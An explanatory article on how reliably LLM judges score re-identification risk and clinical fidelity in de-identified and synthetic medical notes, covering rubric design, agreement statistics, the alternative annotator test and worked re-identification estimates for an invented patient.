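# How reliable are LLM judges of privacy risk and clinical fidelity in medical text?

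## How a language model is used to score medical text

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to score, compare or check a text in place of a human rater. Researchers who prepare medical notes for sharing use LLM judges to measure privacy risk and clinical fidelity. Privacy risk is how easily someone could still work out who the patient is. Clinical fidelity is the degree to which the shared version keeps the clinical facts of its source, without omission, alteration or invention. The two measurements require different information and knowledge, so a judge can be good at one and poor at the other.

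### Three ways to make a note safer to share

Hospitals hold a lot of free text, such as admission notes, discharge summaries and letters. Developers want to use it to build and test tools that summarise records, assign diagnostic codes or support decisions, but they have trouble getting it. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026) write that institutional approval is often slow or unsuccessful, and that removing identifying details does not always satisfy the approvers.

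The traditional way to protect privacy in medical text is de-identification, in which software or a person finds identifying details and deletes them, masks them with a placeholder or replaces them with fictional ones. The usual targets are direct identifiers, such as a name or a record number, which identify a person by themselves. Indirect identifiers, such as age, job or a rare disease, are harder to catch because they identify a person only in combination. *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of indirect identifiers for clinical notes that includes family, appearance, hobbies, criminal history and relative dates.

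*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much identifying information a filter can miss. In a computer-generated record of a 29-year-old woman, software that detects private details replaced her name, street address and social security number with placeholders. It left her date of birth and a list of problems that includes a criminal record, a miscarriage and coronary bypass surgery, which is very unusual at 29. The filtered record kept all its clinical content and most of what makes her recognisable.

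Rewriting goes further, in that a language model writes the whole note again, and the result depends heavily on the instruction. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a paraphrase "preserving every medical fact", the model returned a tidier record that still contained the name and social security number. A second prompt told the model to replace any detail rare enough to help identify the patient with a plausible fictional one. The model removed the original name, but it also replaced the patient's bypass operation with a percutaneous coronary intervention, in which a cardiologist opens the artery through a catheter instead of a surgeon grafting a route around it. Replacing the operation made the patient harder to identify, but it also made the record clinically wrong.

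Some rewriters add random noise to their choice of replacement words. They use a mathematical framework called differential privacy, which limits how much the output can reveal about any one input. In an invented example note from Baroud and colleagues, adding noise to every word changed a patient's "methadone" maintenance to "meth". Their own method adds noise only to words that a detector has flagged as indirect identifiers. It keeps "methadone" but changes thirty years of smoking to fifty months, presumably because the detector flags durations as time expressions.

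Synthesis produces notes about invented patients. Poulett and colleagues take demographics from a population simulator, pick a reason for admission from a hand-made list, and have a language model invent the hospital stay event by event and then write a note for each event. The process uses no real records, so there is nobody to re-identify. Zhao and colleagues also count rewriting as a kind of synthesis, and text that starts from real records can still carry traces of them. Invented notes are less realistic because rare and untidy cases are hard to produce and the model tends to repeat certain details. GPT-4o gave almost every invented patient a penicillin allergy until Poulett and colleagues began drawing allergies at their national rates.

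In real records, some details that help a clinician understand a case, such as an unusual operation or an exact date, also help an outsider narrow down who the patient is. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of the use of language models for de-identification, warns that faulty de-identification can change clinically relevant facts.

### An invented patient

For example, a source note describes a 54-year-old woman who works as a paediatric cardiologist in a named town. She has granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of small and medium-sized blood vessels. She coughed up blood after stopping azathioprine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. She has no penicillin allergy. The released text, the version for sharing, describes a woman in her fifties who works in health care, has granulomatosis with polyangiitis, and coughed up blood after a treatment change.

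A privacy score has to depend on the combination of details left in the text. A search for direct identifiers finds nothing in the released note, which has no name or town and only a vague job, but the note still includes the disease, granulomatosis with polyangiitis. The NIH, the US government's medical research agency, gives a figure of 50,000 people with it in the United States, or roughly one in 7,000. A town of 20,000 would have about three, and sex, age or occupation could narrow that further. A reader who knows which hospital supplied the notes can guess the area. Colleagues may also know who has the disease, and official records may list them. According to the NHS page on the disease, a patient's care team will pass their information to a national rare disease register unless they opt out. So the score needs to reflect re-identification risk, the chance that a specified attacker with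 specified outside information links the text to the right person.

A fidelity score has to depend on what the source contained. The most serious loss here comes from replacing the fact that she stopped azathioprine with "a treatment change". Patient.info's *Granulomatosis with polyangiitis* lists azathioprine among the drugs used once stronger treatment has brought the disease into remission. Coughing up blood is a sign of trouble in the lungs, which the patient organisation NORD lists among the parts of the body the disease affects. A clinician who reads that she stopped azathioprine and then coughed up blood will therefore think of a relapse. Nothing in the released text is false, but it no longer supports that inference, because "a treatment change" is equally consistent with a side effect of a new drug.

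The allergy line is also missing, so a reader cannot tell whether the patient has no allergies or nobody asked. Removing the town should not lower the fidelity score. If it does, the score is measuring resemblance to the source rather than clinical fidelity.

### From note to score

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure. The judge receives a type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, a reference to compare it with. It returns a result, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

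The first design decision is whether to give the judge a reference, which here is the source note. Privacy researchers do both. A judge that sees only the released text is roughly in an outsider's position. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) collected ratings of single texts in this way, but its ratings measure privacy sensitivity, or how private the content seems, which can be high even for a text that nobody could trace. A judge that also sees the source can look for details that the rewrite failed to remove. Baroud and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the original and rewritten notes and asked it to count the distinct personal identifiers that had leaked, with zero as the perfect score. In the cardiologist's case, the count depends on whether "in her fifties" is a leaked age or a successfully blurred one, so the prompt has to specify how to treat it.

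A judge of fidelity needs the source text. If the released text leaves out an allergy recorded in the source, a judge without the source cannot detect the omission and can assess only whether the note is plausible. For wholly synthetic notes, Poulett and colleagues treat the event description and patient details they gave the generator as the source. A judge that reads source notes must run in an environment where those notes are permitted.

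Researchers may also withhold information from the judge on purpose. *Masking Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of de-identification for medical images and text, did not tell its judges which privacy treatment was used for each answer, so the label could not influence the score.

The next part is the rubric, the written scoring criteria. A thin rubric only names a quality and a scale, while an anchored one also describes what each point on the scale means. *Anonpsy* (2026), on de-identifying psychiatric narratives, has a five-point scale for re-identification risk. Scores of 1 and 2 are for generic narratives that nobody would recall, and scores of 3 and above are for those that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly link to a particular person. Human raters used this scale, but it could go into a judge's prompt unchanged. Specifying the attacker matters because the released text probably deserves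 a 3 or more if the attacker is a colleague of the cardiologist, but may deserve a 1 if the attacker is a stranger.

Some rubrics have the judge score privacy and utility in a single response. *Need to Know* (2026), a paper on rewriting users' questions before they reach an outside model, had one judge return scores from 0 to 1 for re-identification risk and utility, along with flags for four kinds of privacy leak. This saves model calls, but the judge's impression of one quality could influence its score for the other.

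The judge's output may be a number, a label, a count or a paragraph of reasoning. Researchers then combine these outputs, first within each text and then across texts. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for combining yes-or-no checks within a text. The strict rule requires the text to pass every check, and the other allows one failure. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good texts, and the errors are independent, the strict rule passes only about 60% of good texts (0.95¹⁰), even though each check would look reasonable on its own.

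Evaluators usually summarize scores across texts as an average or the percentage that passed. For privacy, an average can mislead. If 100 of 1,000 notes leak one identifier each, the average is 0.1 leaks per note. The average is the same if ten notes leak ten identifiers each, but those ten patients are far more exposed.

### Scores, choices and checks

Judges work in three formats, which *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) defines under slightly different names. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one text on a numerical scale. This gives every note a score that is easy to average, but unless the rubric describes what the scores mean, the model alone determines what separates a 2 from a 3.

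In a pairwise choice, the judge receives two versions of a text and picks the one that is more private or more faithful. For the cardiologist, these might be the released text above and a variant that replaces the diagnosis with "an autoimmune disease". The judge should pick the variant as more private and the released text as more faithful. Pairwise choices need no scale, but they only compare the two versions, and the more private one may still be unsafe to release. The order in which the versions appear can affect the result, so Pombal and colleagues run every comparison twice, once in each order.

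A pass-or-fail check is a yes-or-no question about one criterion, such as whether the released text names a place or says which drug the patient stopped. A person can verify each answer quickly, but a checklist of diagnoses and drugs won't catch the missing allergy line. A single broad check can pass text that lacks an important detail. *Masking Is Not Enough* uses a prompt that gives a 1 to an answer that is "mostly correct" and captures the clinical meaning. Under that rule, the cardiologist's released text might well pass whether or not it mentions azathioprine.

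### Why researchers do not simply ask clinicians

Clinicians are the natural raters, but their time is scarce. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in health care, cites an evaluation of clinical summaries in which physicians took about ten minutes per summary and the LLM judge took 22 seconds. At those rates, 10,000 notes would take physicians nearly 1,700 hours and the judge about 61, and copies of the judge can run in parallel. In another project in the review, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements drawn from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays.

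Using a language model as a judge can cost very little. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, evaluating 86 letters with a commercial OpenAI model cost about 20 cents in total. At that price, researchers can score every note instead of a sample, and score them all again each time they adjust a prompt.

### Reliability and validity

None of these advantages shows that the scores are right. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if it measures the right thing. Chehbouni and colleagues connect reliability with random error and validity with systematic error, which runs in a consistent direction. Repetition helps only with random error. Averaging five runs will steady a judge whose scores vary between 3 and 4, but it won't correct one that consistently fails to detect omissions, such as a missing allergy.

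*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how a judge responds to edits. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and let T(x) be the same text after an edit. Invariance, S, is the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x) when the edit should make no difference. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the correct verdict. A judge that answers "4 out of 5" to everything has S = 1 and R = 0, so a high S alone does not show that a judge works.

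Whether an edit should change the score depends on whether the judge is scoring privacy or fidelity. Replacing "coughed up blood" with "haemoptysis" should change neither score. Putting the town back into the cardiologist's released text should raise the privacy risk and leave fidelity unchanged. Adding "no penicillin allergy" should improve fidelity and barely change the risk. Restoring "stopped azathioprine" should improve fidelity a good deal and raise the risk slightly, since a colleague may remember which drug she was on.

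## What agreement with experts measures, and what a small panel can show

To check a judge, researchers usually have experts and the judge rate the same texts (the validation sample), then measure how closely the ratings agree. The result depends heavily on the statistic they choose and the texts they sample.

### Ninety-two per cent agreement

Suppose an expert and a judge each label 100 released texts as safe or unsafe to share. They agree that 90 are safe and 2 are unsafe. The expert alone calls another 4 unsafe, and the judge alone calls a different 4 unsafe. Percent agreement, the share of texts they both label the same way, is 92%.

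Most of that comes from the fact that nearly all the texts are safe. The expert and the judge each call 6% of texts unsafe, and two raters who handed out labels at random at that rate would agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of texts. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

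For patients, the more important result is that the judge found only 2 of the 6 texts the expert called unsafe. With so few unsafe texts, this detection rate is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the result) runs from about 10% to 70%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about 85 unsafe texts. If 6% of texts are unsafe, the expert would have to read about 1,400 to find that many, unless the researchers add texts they already know to be unsafe.

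### Statistics for scales and larger panels

Plain kappa is too strict for a rating scale because it treats a 4 against a 5 as being as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the gap squared, so a three-point gap has nine times the penalty of a one-point gap. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average expected by chance. It can be high when a judge's scores are close to the expert's, even if they rarely match exactly.

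The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the texts, rather than from noise or differences between raters. It is higher when raters can tell good texts from bad ones. If a judge always scores a point higher than the expert, this lowers the absolute-agreement version of the ICC but not the consistency version.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two raters, it is close to kappa. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits panels whose members each rate a different subset of texts.

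Gwet's coefficient (AC1 for labels, AC2 for scales) has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of texts that the raters call unsafe. In the example, this term is 11.3%, compared with 88.7% for kappa, so AC1 is 0.91. The usual argument for Gwet's coefficient is that when one label is rare, kappa can be low even if raters agree on almost everything. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this the kappa paradox.

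AC1 is a reasonable summary of how often two raters give the same label, but a poor guide to whether a judge can find rare unsafe texts. The table compares the example judge with one that calls every text safe and one that also reaches 92% agreement, but on a sample where half the texts are unsafe.

| | Judge in the example | Judge that calls everything safe | 92% agreement, half the texts unsafe |
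|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts found | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 46 of 50 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The judge that calls everything safe is useless, and it has the highest percent agreement and the highest AC1 in the table.

Something similar happens with real judges. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on German clinical texts. In one task, the models looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. The combination of model and prompt that caught the most harmful content, 90% of it, had the lowest AC1, 0.52, compared with a median of about 0.84. Presumably it raised many false alarms. A researcher who chose the judge with the highest AC1 would have rejected the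 one that caught the most harmful content.

### Why values from different studies are not comparable

Chance-corrected measures such as kappa depend on the mix of texts as well as on the raters. In the table, 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.29 or 0.84, depending on how many texts are unsafe. Two studies with the same rate of agreement can therefore report very different kappas because one sampled riskier notes.

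Measured agreement also depends on the choice of coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, the same ratings by one pair of raters gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On the verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed, which many medical papers use, the kappa indicates "moderate" agreement and the AC1 "substantial" agreement. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, and the cut-offs are inappropriate for AC1, according to the radiology overview.

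An ICC can vary even more, because it may describe a single rater or the average of a panel. *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* reports both. For ratings of how well handlers could control their dogs, the ICC was 0.752 for the panel's average and 0.168 for a single rater. Averaging cancels much of the individual raters' noise, so the higher figure is not evidence that any one rater is reliable. If a paper reports an ICC of 0.75 without specifying the version, readers can't tell whether it describes one rater or the panel's average.

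### Agreement among the experts as a yardstick

The natural comparison for a judge's kappa is how well the experts agree with each other on the same texts, using the same rubric and statistic, since no value of kappa is good or bad in itself. Pakull and colleagues make this comparison. The AC1 among their experts was 0.51 when they judged which of two discharge summaries was more complete, and 0.93 when they judged which one a human had written. If a judge's AC1 with the experts were 0.5, it would agree with them about as well as they agree with each other on completeness, but far less well on authorship.

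How a judge's agreement with an expert compares with agreement between experts can also differ by criterion within one study. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which concerns answers to eye patients' questions, the kappa between the judge and a senior ophthalmologist was higher than that between the two doctors for accuracy (0.79 against 0.66) but lower for completeness (0.44 against 0.57).

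The comparison is only fair if the judge and the experts are measured against the same target, and often they aren't. Many researchers compare the judge with the experts' consensus but compare the experts with one another. The consensus is less noisy than any individual expert's labels, which makes the judge look better. Suppose three experts each label 90% of texts correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 82% of texts. Their majority vote is right 97% of the time, so a judge that is also right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, agrees with the majority on 88%. The judge appears to be six points better than the experts even though it is exactly as accurate as each of them.

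*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a validation study of a safety test for chatbots, compares the judge with clinicians in two ways. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. When the researchers added the judge to the panel as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, 0.01 below the clinicians' agreement with one another. The second comparison is fairer, and by that measure the judge was about as good as another clinician.

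Even in a fair comparison, a judge that agrees with experts better than they agree with each other may still be wrong, because it may share their mistakes. Suppose three clinicians read the released text about the cardiologist and none of them notices that the allergy line is missing. A judge that catches the omission will then have lower agreement with them than one that misses it. The same happens with privacy if nobody on the panel thinks of the rare disease register. *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* treats its expert ratings as an operational reference, not as definitive truth. Genovese and colleagues add that clinicians disagree about subtle categories such as harm, and that people who wrote the reference text may have had information that the health record lacks. To find out who is right, researchers need a reference standard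 that doesn't depend on opinion, such as errors they planted themselves.

### A formal rule for replacing a human rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with human raters into a yes-or-no rule. The test needs at least three human raters. The researcher sets one aside and checks, for each text, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. This gives the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as that rater, and the share on which that rater is at least as close as the judge.

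The judge wins against that rater if its proportion is significantly higher than the rater's minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The researcher repeats this with each rater and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the raters. Comparing the judge and the human with the same remaining raters avoids the consensus problem.

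Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most. Suppose a judge is closer than the expert on 10% of texts, the expert is closer on 25%, and they tie on the rest. Counting ties for both, the proportions are 0.75 for the judge and 0.90 for the expert. With ε at 0.2 and several hundred texts, the judge would probably pass, although the expert was closer two and a half times as often. That may be acceptable for ranking summarisation tools. A hospital deciding which notes to release should probably use a much smaller ε, and Calderon and colleagues give the consequences of mistakes as one of the grounds for choosing it.

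The test normally requires 50 to 100 texts, and its standard statistics need at least 30. Across ten datasets, the six models tested often passed and often failed, sometimes on the same material. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour features but did poorly on shape.

Skewed ratings can distort this test's results too. In one dataset of summaries, human raters gave the top score for consistency (whether the facts match the source) 89% of the time. The only model to pass on that criterion was Mistral-v3, a small model whose scores were similarly skewed towards the top. Across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the rare scores to deal with this. They also prove that, for labels, the best possible judge under their test always predicts the raters' majority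 vote. Passing therefore means that the judge resembles the panel, including where the panel is mistaken.

The test needs the same raters to label every text, which is difficult in practice. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and three human ratings for each, swaps one of the three for the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The judge passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. If the experts' alpha is 0.60, for example, their disagreement is 0.40, which may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

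Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and with the best prompt for each combination they passed in 95. In simulations with 100 texts, 88% of the judges that were better than the humans passed. On a set of images with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So agreement with a good panel can be a fair proxy for accuracy, at least for everyday images that people label correctly 94% of the time.

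The test is unreliable when the human raters agree too little with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement among the humans fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when that agreement is at least 0.2. They also say that bias shared by humans and models limits every test that relies on human ratings.

### How large expert panels usually are

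*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated the medical output of language models. Of these, 21 had six or more raters, 25 had three to five, and three did not describe their panels clearly. The other 22, nearly a third, had one or two raters, which is too few for the alternative annotator test.

Researchers mostly made their own measuring instruments. Twenty-four studies used five-point scales and 23 used rubrics that the researchers had written, while only two relied on a validated instrument alone. Five studies did not define the qualities they rated. The limitation the studies reported most often was the subjectivity of their raters. In the clinical studies, the next most common was having too few raters.

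Yang and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the trustworthiness of the model's answers. They recorded who the raters were and what scale they used, but did not count how many studies measured agreement among the raters, so their review doesn't show how common that basic check is. They found that some panels rated things outside their expertise, such as clinicians judging how easily patients would understand a text. The same mismatch is likely in privacy work, because a clinician who knows whether a drug omitted from a text matters may not know what a stranger could learn from public records.

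### Thirty pairs from ten cases

*MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes case reports on rare diseases from patients' notes. Chu and colleagues used language models to score most of the system's output, and checked the judge against a small panel of five clinicians on ten hospital cases. Each clinician reviewed six cases, giving three reviews per case and 30 in total. Chu and colleagues paired each review with the judge's assessment of the same output.

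For four of the five qualities, both sides used a 10-point scale, and a pair counted as agreeing if the scores were no more than two points apart. The fifth, hallucination (invented content), was scored pass or fail. The table uses Wilson intervals, which are standard for small samples and assume that the 30 pairs are independent.

| Quality | Pairs in agreement | 95% interval | Weighted kappa | ICC |
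|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 23 of 30 | 59–88% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Clinical coherence | 24 of 30 | 63–90% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Omission | 26 of 30 | 70–95% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Citation accuracy | 24 of 30 | 63–90% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Hallucination | 30 of 30 | 89–100% | undefined | undefined |

A two-point tolerance is generous on a 10-point scale. Two raters picking scores at random would agree 44% of the time, because 44 of the 100 possible score pairs are within two points of each other. Real raters rarely use the whole scale. If both sides spread their scores evenly from 5 to 9, chance agreement rises to 76%, close to the 77% observed for factuality. If both stay within the same three neighbouring points, it is 100%. Such clustering is plausible here, because the experts' mean scores in a larger evaluation in the same paper all fell between 7.4 and 7.9.

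The kappas and ICCs are much better evidence, since they involve no tolerance. Values around 0.7 mean that the judge's scores rose and fell with the experts' well beyond chance. They also rank the qualities differently from the counts. Omission has the highest count among the scaled qualities and the lowest kappa, as one would expect if its scores were bunched together. From the counts alone, a reader would conclude that the judge is best at noticing omissions.

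These coefficients are uncertain too. For an ICC of 0.74 from 30 independent pairs, an approximate 95% interval is 0.52 to 0.87, which covers both "moderate" and "good" on one of the scales quoted in *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*. That paper restricts the scale to studies with at least 30 varied targets and three raters. MedCaseAgent's calibration has 30 pairs but only ten cases.

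The three pairs from one case are not independent. If a report contains an error that is easy to miss, all three experts may disagree with the judge for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per case and ρ is the correlation between pairs from the same case. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the 30 pairs carry as much information as 15 independent ones, and the interval around 80% agreement widens from 63–90% to 55–93%. If pairs from the same case always agreed or disagreed together, there would effectively be ten observations, and the interval would be 49–94%. The true ρ is unknown. Each expert also contributed six reviews, which is another source of dependence. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficients are descriptive and do not account for repeated cases or clinicians.

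For comparison, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial joints, calculated in advance that it needed 59 scans to test its kappa against a value of 0.5.

The perfect score for hallucination is the least informative row in the table because it does not test whether the judge can detect invented facts. The experts found no invented content in any of the 30 reviews, so a judge that passed everything would also have scored 30 out of 30. Kappa is undefined because the judge and the experts used only one label, which makes chance agreement 100% and the formula zero divided by zero.

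The results also omit how well the experts agreed with each other, which Chu and colleagues could have calculated from the three reviews of each case. Without that figure, a kappa of 0.74 could be as high as a fourth expert would reach, or clearly lower.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the calibration supports using their judges for large-scale comparisons alongside clinicians' evaluation. On their main benchmark of 584 cases, the judges score citation depth, patient-history nuance, clinical coherence, image integration and readability. Of these five qualities, the clinicians checked only clinical coherence.

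## Re-identification risk and what a judge's privacy score captures

A privacy score is useful if it tracks the chance that someone will identify the patient. That chance depends on who is trying and what else they can look up, and most judge prompts specify neither. Researchers can instead run an attack test, in which they try to infer attributes or identities from the released text and count how often they succeed. Judge scores and attack tests sometimes rank the same texts in opposite orders.

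### Singling out, linkage and inference

An attacker singles out a patient by finding a combination of details that only one person in a group has. A colleague of the invented cardiologist, for example, may know only one woman in her fifties with granulomatosis with polyangiitis. Linkage connects the text to another record about the same person, such as a register entry or a news story, which may supply the name. Attribute inference means working out something the text does not state, such as the patient's sex from a pronoun left in by mistake. This does not necessarily identify the patient, but it reduces the number of people the text could describe.

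The best-known linkage attack used structured data rather than free text. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital data on Massachusetts state employees that had names removed but still included postcode, birth date and sex. She compared the data with the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor lived. Six voters shared the governor's birth date, three of those were men, and only one lived in his postcode.

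Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same indirect identifiers as at least k − 1 others. With k = 5, an attacker who knows all of a patient's indirect identifiers still has at least five records to choose from. But k-anonymity does not stop attribute inference. If all the matching records list HIV, the attacker learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is the patient's.

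The definition suits tables, where someone can decide in advance which columns an attacker might know. A clinical note has no columns, and almost any phrase in it could be an indirect identifier for somebody. Nearly every note in a collection has a unique combination of details. A more useful measure for free text is the number of people in the outside world who fit the details an attacker could plausibly know.

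### What the law requires

The US health privacy rules (HIPAA) offer two routes to de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers, dates more exact than a year and most places smaller than a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical training concludes and documents that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient by combining the data with other reasonably available information.

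The cardiologist's released text would probably pass Safe Harbor. It has no name, date or town, and Safe Harbor's list of identifiers doesn't include diagnoses or general lines of work. The list's final catch-all covers only other unique characteristics, and a disease that tens of thousands of Americans have is not unique. An expert might still reject the text if the anticipated recipient were a research group at the patient's own hospital.

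EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. Whether information is anonymous depends on all the means that anybody is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, time and technology involved. In a 2014 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities recommended checking whether an attacker could still single out a person, link records about them or infer things about them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the same coded data can be personal for the organisation that has the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

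A judge could help with Safe Harbor, since most of it is a checklist that can be applied to the text alone. Expert Determination and the EU test also depend on who receives the text and on outside information, and a judge has these details only if the prompt supplies them.

### Sensitive is not the same as identifiable

A text can have high privacy sensitivity and almost no re-identification risk. For example, a note might read only "a woman in her thirties became suicidal after an affair ended". Most people would call this very private, but it fits thousands of women, so nobody could tell which one it describes.

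A note can also identify a patient without revealing anything embarrassing. Anyone with a staff directory can name the patient in "The only paediatric cardiologist in the town had a routine flu vaccination." A judge that reacts to sensitive content would score the first note as risky and this one as safe, which is the wrong way round for deciding what to release.

Sensitivity still matters, because it affects how much harm follows if someone identifies the patient, but using one score for both sensitivity and re-identification risk is a problem. The 677 people surveyed in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* rated sensitivity, so a judge's agreement with them doesn't show that the judge can estimate re-identification risk.

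### One text, three populations

The released text about the cardiologist describes a woman in her fifties with a rare disease. Suppose that 7% of people are women in their fifties and that the disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, regardless of age or sex. The expected number of people who match the description is the population multiplied by 0.07 and by 0.0001.

That is 70 people in a country of 10 million. If the attacker knows which hospital the note came from and it serves 500,000 people, the expected number of matches falls to 3.5. In a town of 40,000 it is 0.28, so most towns of that size have nobody who matches. Since this patient lives in the town, she is probably the only match.

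The attacker's chance of success follows from these figures. Suppose the attacker can list everyone who matches and picks one at random. If other people match independently of one another, and M is the expected number who do, the chance of picking the right person is (1 − e⁻ᴹ) / M.

| Where the attacker knows she lives | Expected matches (M) | Chance of a correct pick |
|---|---|---|
| Country of 10 million | 70 | 1.4% |
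| Hospital catchment of 500,000 | 3.5 | 28% |
| Town of 40,000 | 0.28 | 87% |

The text is identical in every row, so a judge given only the text has no basis for choosing between a 1% risk and an 87% risk, though it may still produce a confident number.

These figures also assume an attacker who can list the people who match. A clinician at the hospital or someone with access to the disease register can do this, but a stranger usually cannot find out who has a rare disease. The risk from most strangers is therefore lower than the table shows, and the risk from a colleague who remembers the case is close to 100% in every row.

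Vague details can raise the risk of re-identification more than they seem to. The released text also says that the patient "works in health care", a blurred version of "paediatric cardiologist". If one in ten women of her age works in health care, M in the hospital's catchment falls from 3.5 to 0.35, and the chance of a correct pick triples from 28% to 84%.

As a patient talks in a recorded consultation, fewer people match the details she has given. Her age and sex match 35,000 people in the catchment area. Adding her diagnosis reduces the expected number of matches to 3.5, and adding her job reduces it to 0.35. No single remark identifies her, so a judge that scores a long transcript in separate chunks could pass every chunk even though the whole conversation identifies her.

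### What judges are asked to score

The judge that Baroud and colleagues used for clinical notes returns a count of leaked items. Their prompt opens with "personal information or indirectly identifiable information", but its scale is a count of pieces of "potentially sensitive or private information". The prompt therefore covers both identifiability and sensitivity, and a suicide attempt could add to the count even if it wouldn't help anyone identify the patient. The judge must return only an integer, so nobody can check which items it counted.

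Even a perfect count of leaked items would be a weak guide to risk, because it gives every item equal weight, and some narrow the search far more than others. For the cardiologist's text, hiding her sex would roughly double the number of people who match, while hiding the disease would multiply it by 10,000.

A rating can in principle weigh details against each other. *Guardians of the data* (Schiezaro, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested software that masks identifying details in Brazilian medical records. Gemini 2.5 Pro read three versions of each record: the original, one anonymised by a person and one anonymised by a model. The judge scored each version from 0 to 10 on technical performance (whether the right details were masked), information loss and re-identification risk, and justified each score in a short paragraph.

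Re-identification risk is defined as the likelihood that someone could reverse-engineer the masked information or link it to an identifiable person. The definition doesn't specify an attacker, so the judge has to assume one, and may assume a different one for each record. The judge also sees the original text, including the information that was masked. This helps it detect names that the software missed, but probably makes it harder to estimate whether an outsider could guess the masked information.

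Schiezaro and colleagues also used the F1 score to measure how well each system detected identifying details. The score combines precision (the share of the system's masks that were correct) with recall (the share of identifying details it found). Each mask also needed the right category, so a hospital labelled as an organisation counted as an error even though the mask hid it. On the 201 real records in the test set, GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.936, and GPT-4o mini lowest, at 0.826. A Portuguese language model that other developers had already trained to find names in legal text scored 0.901.

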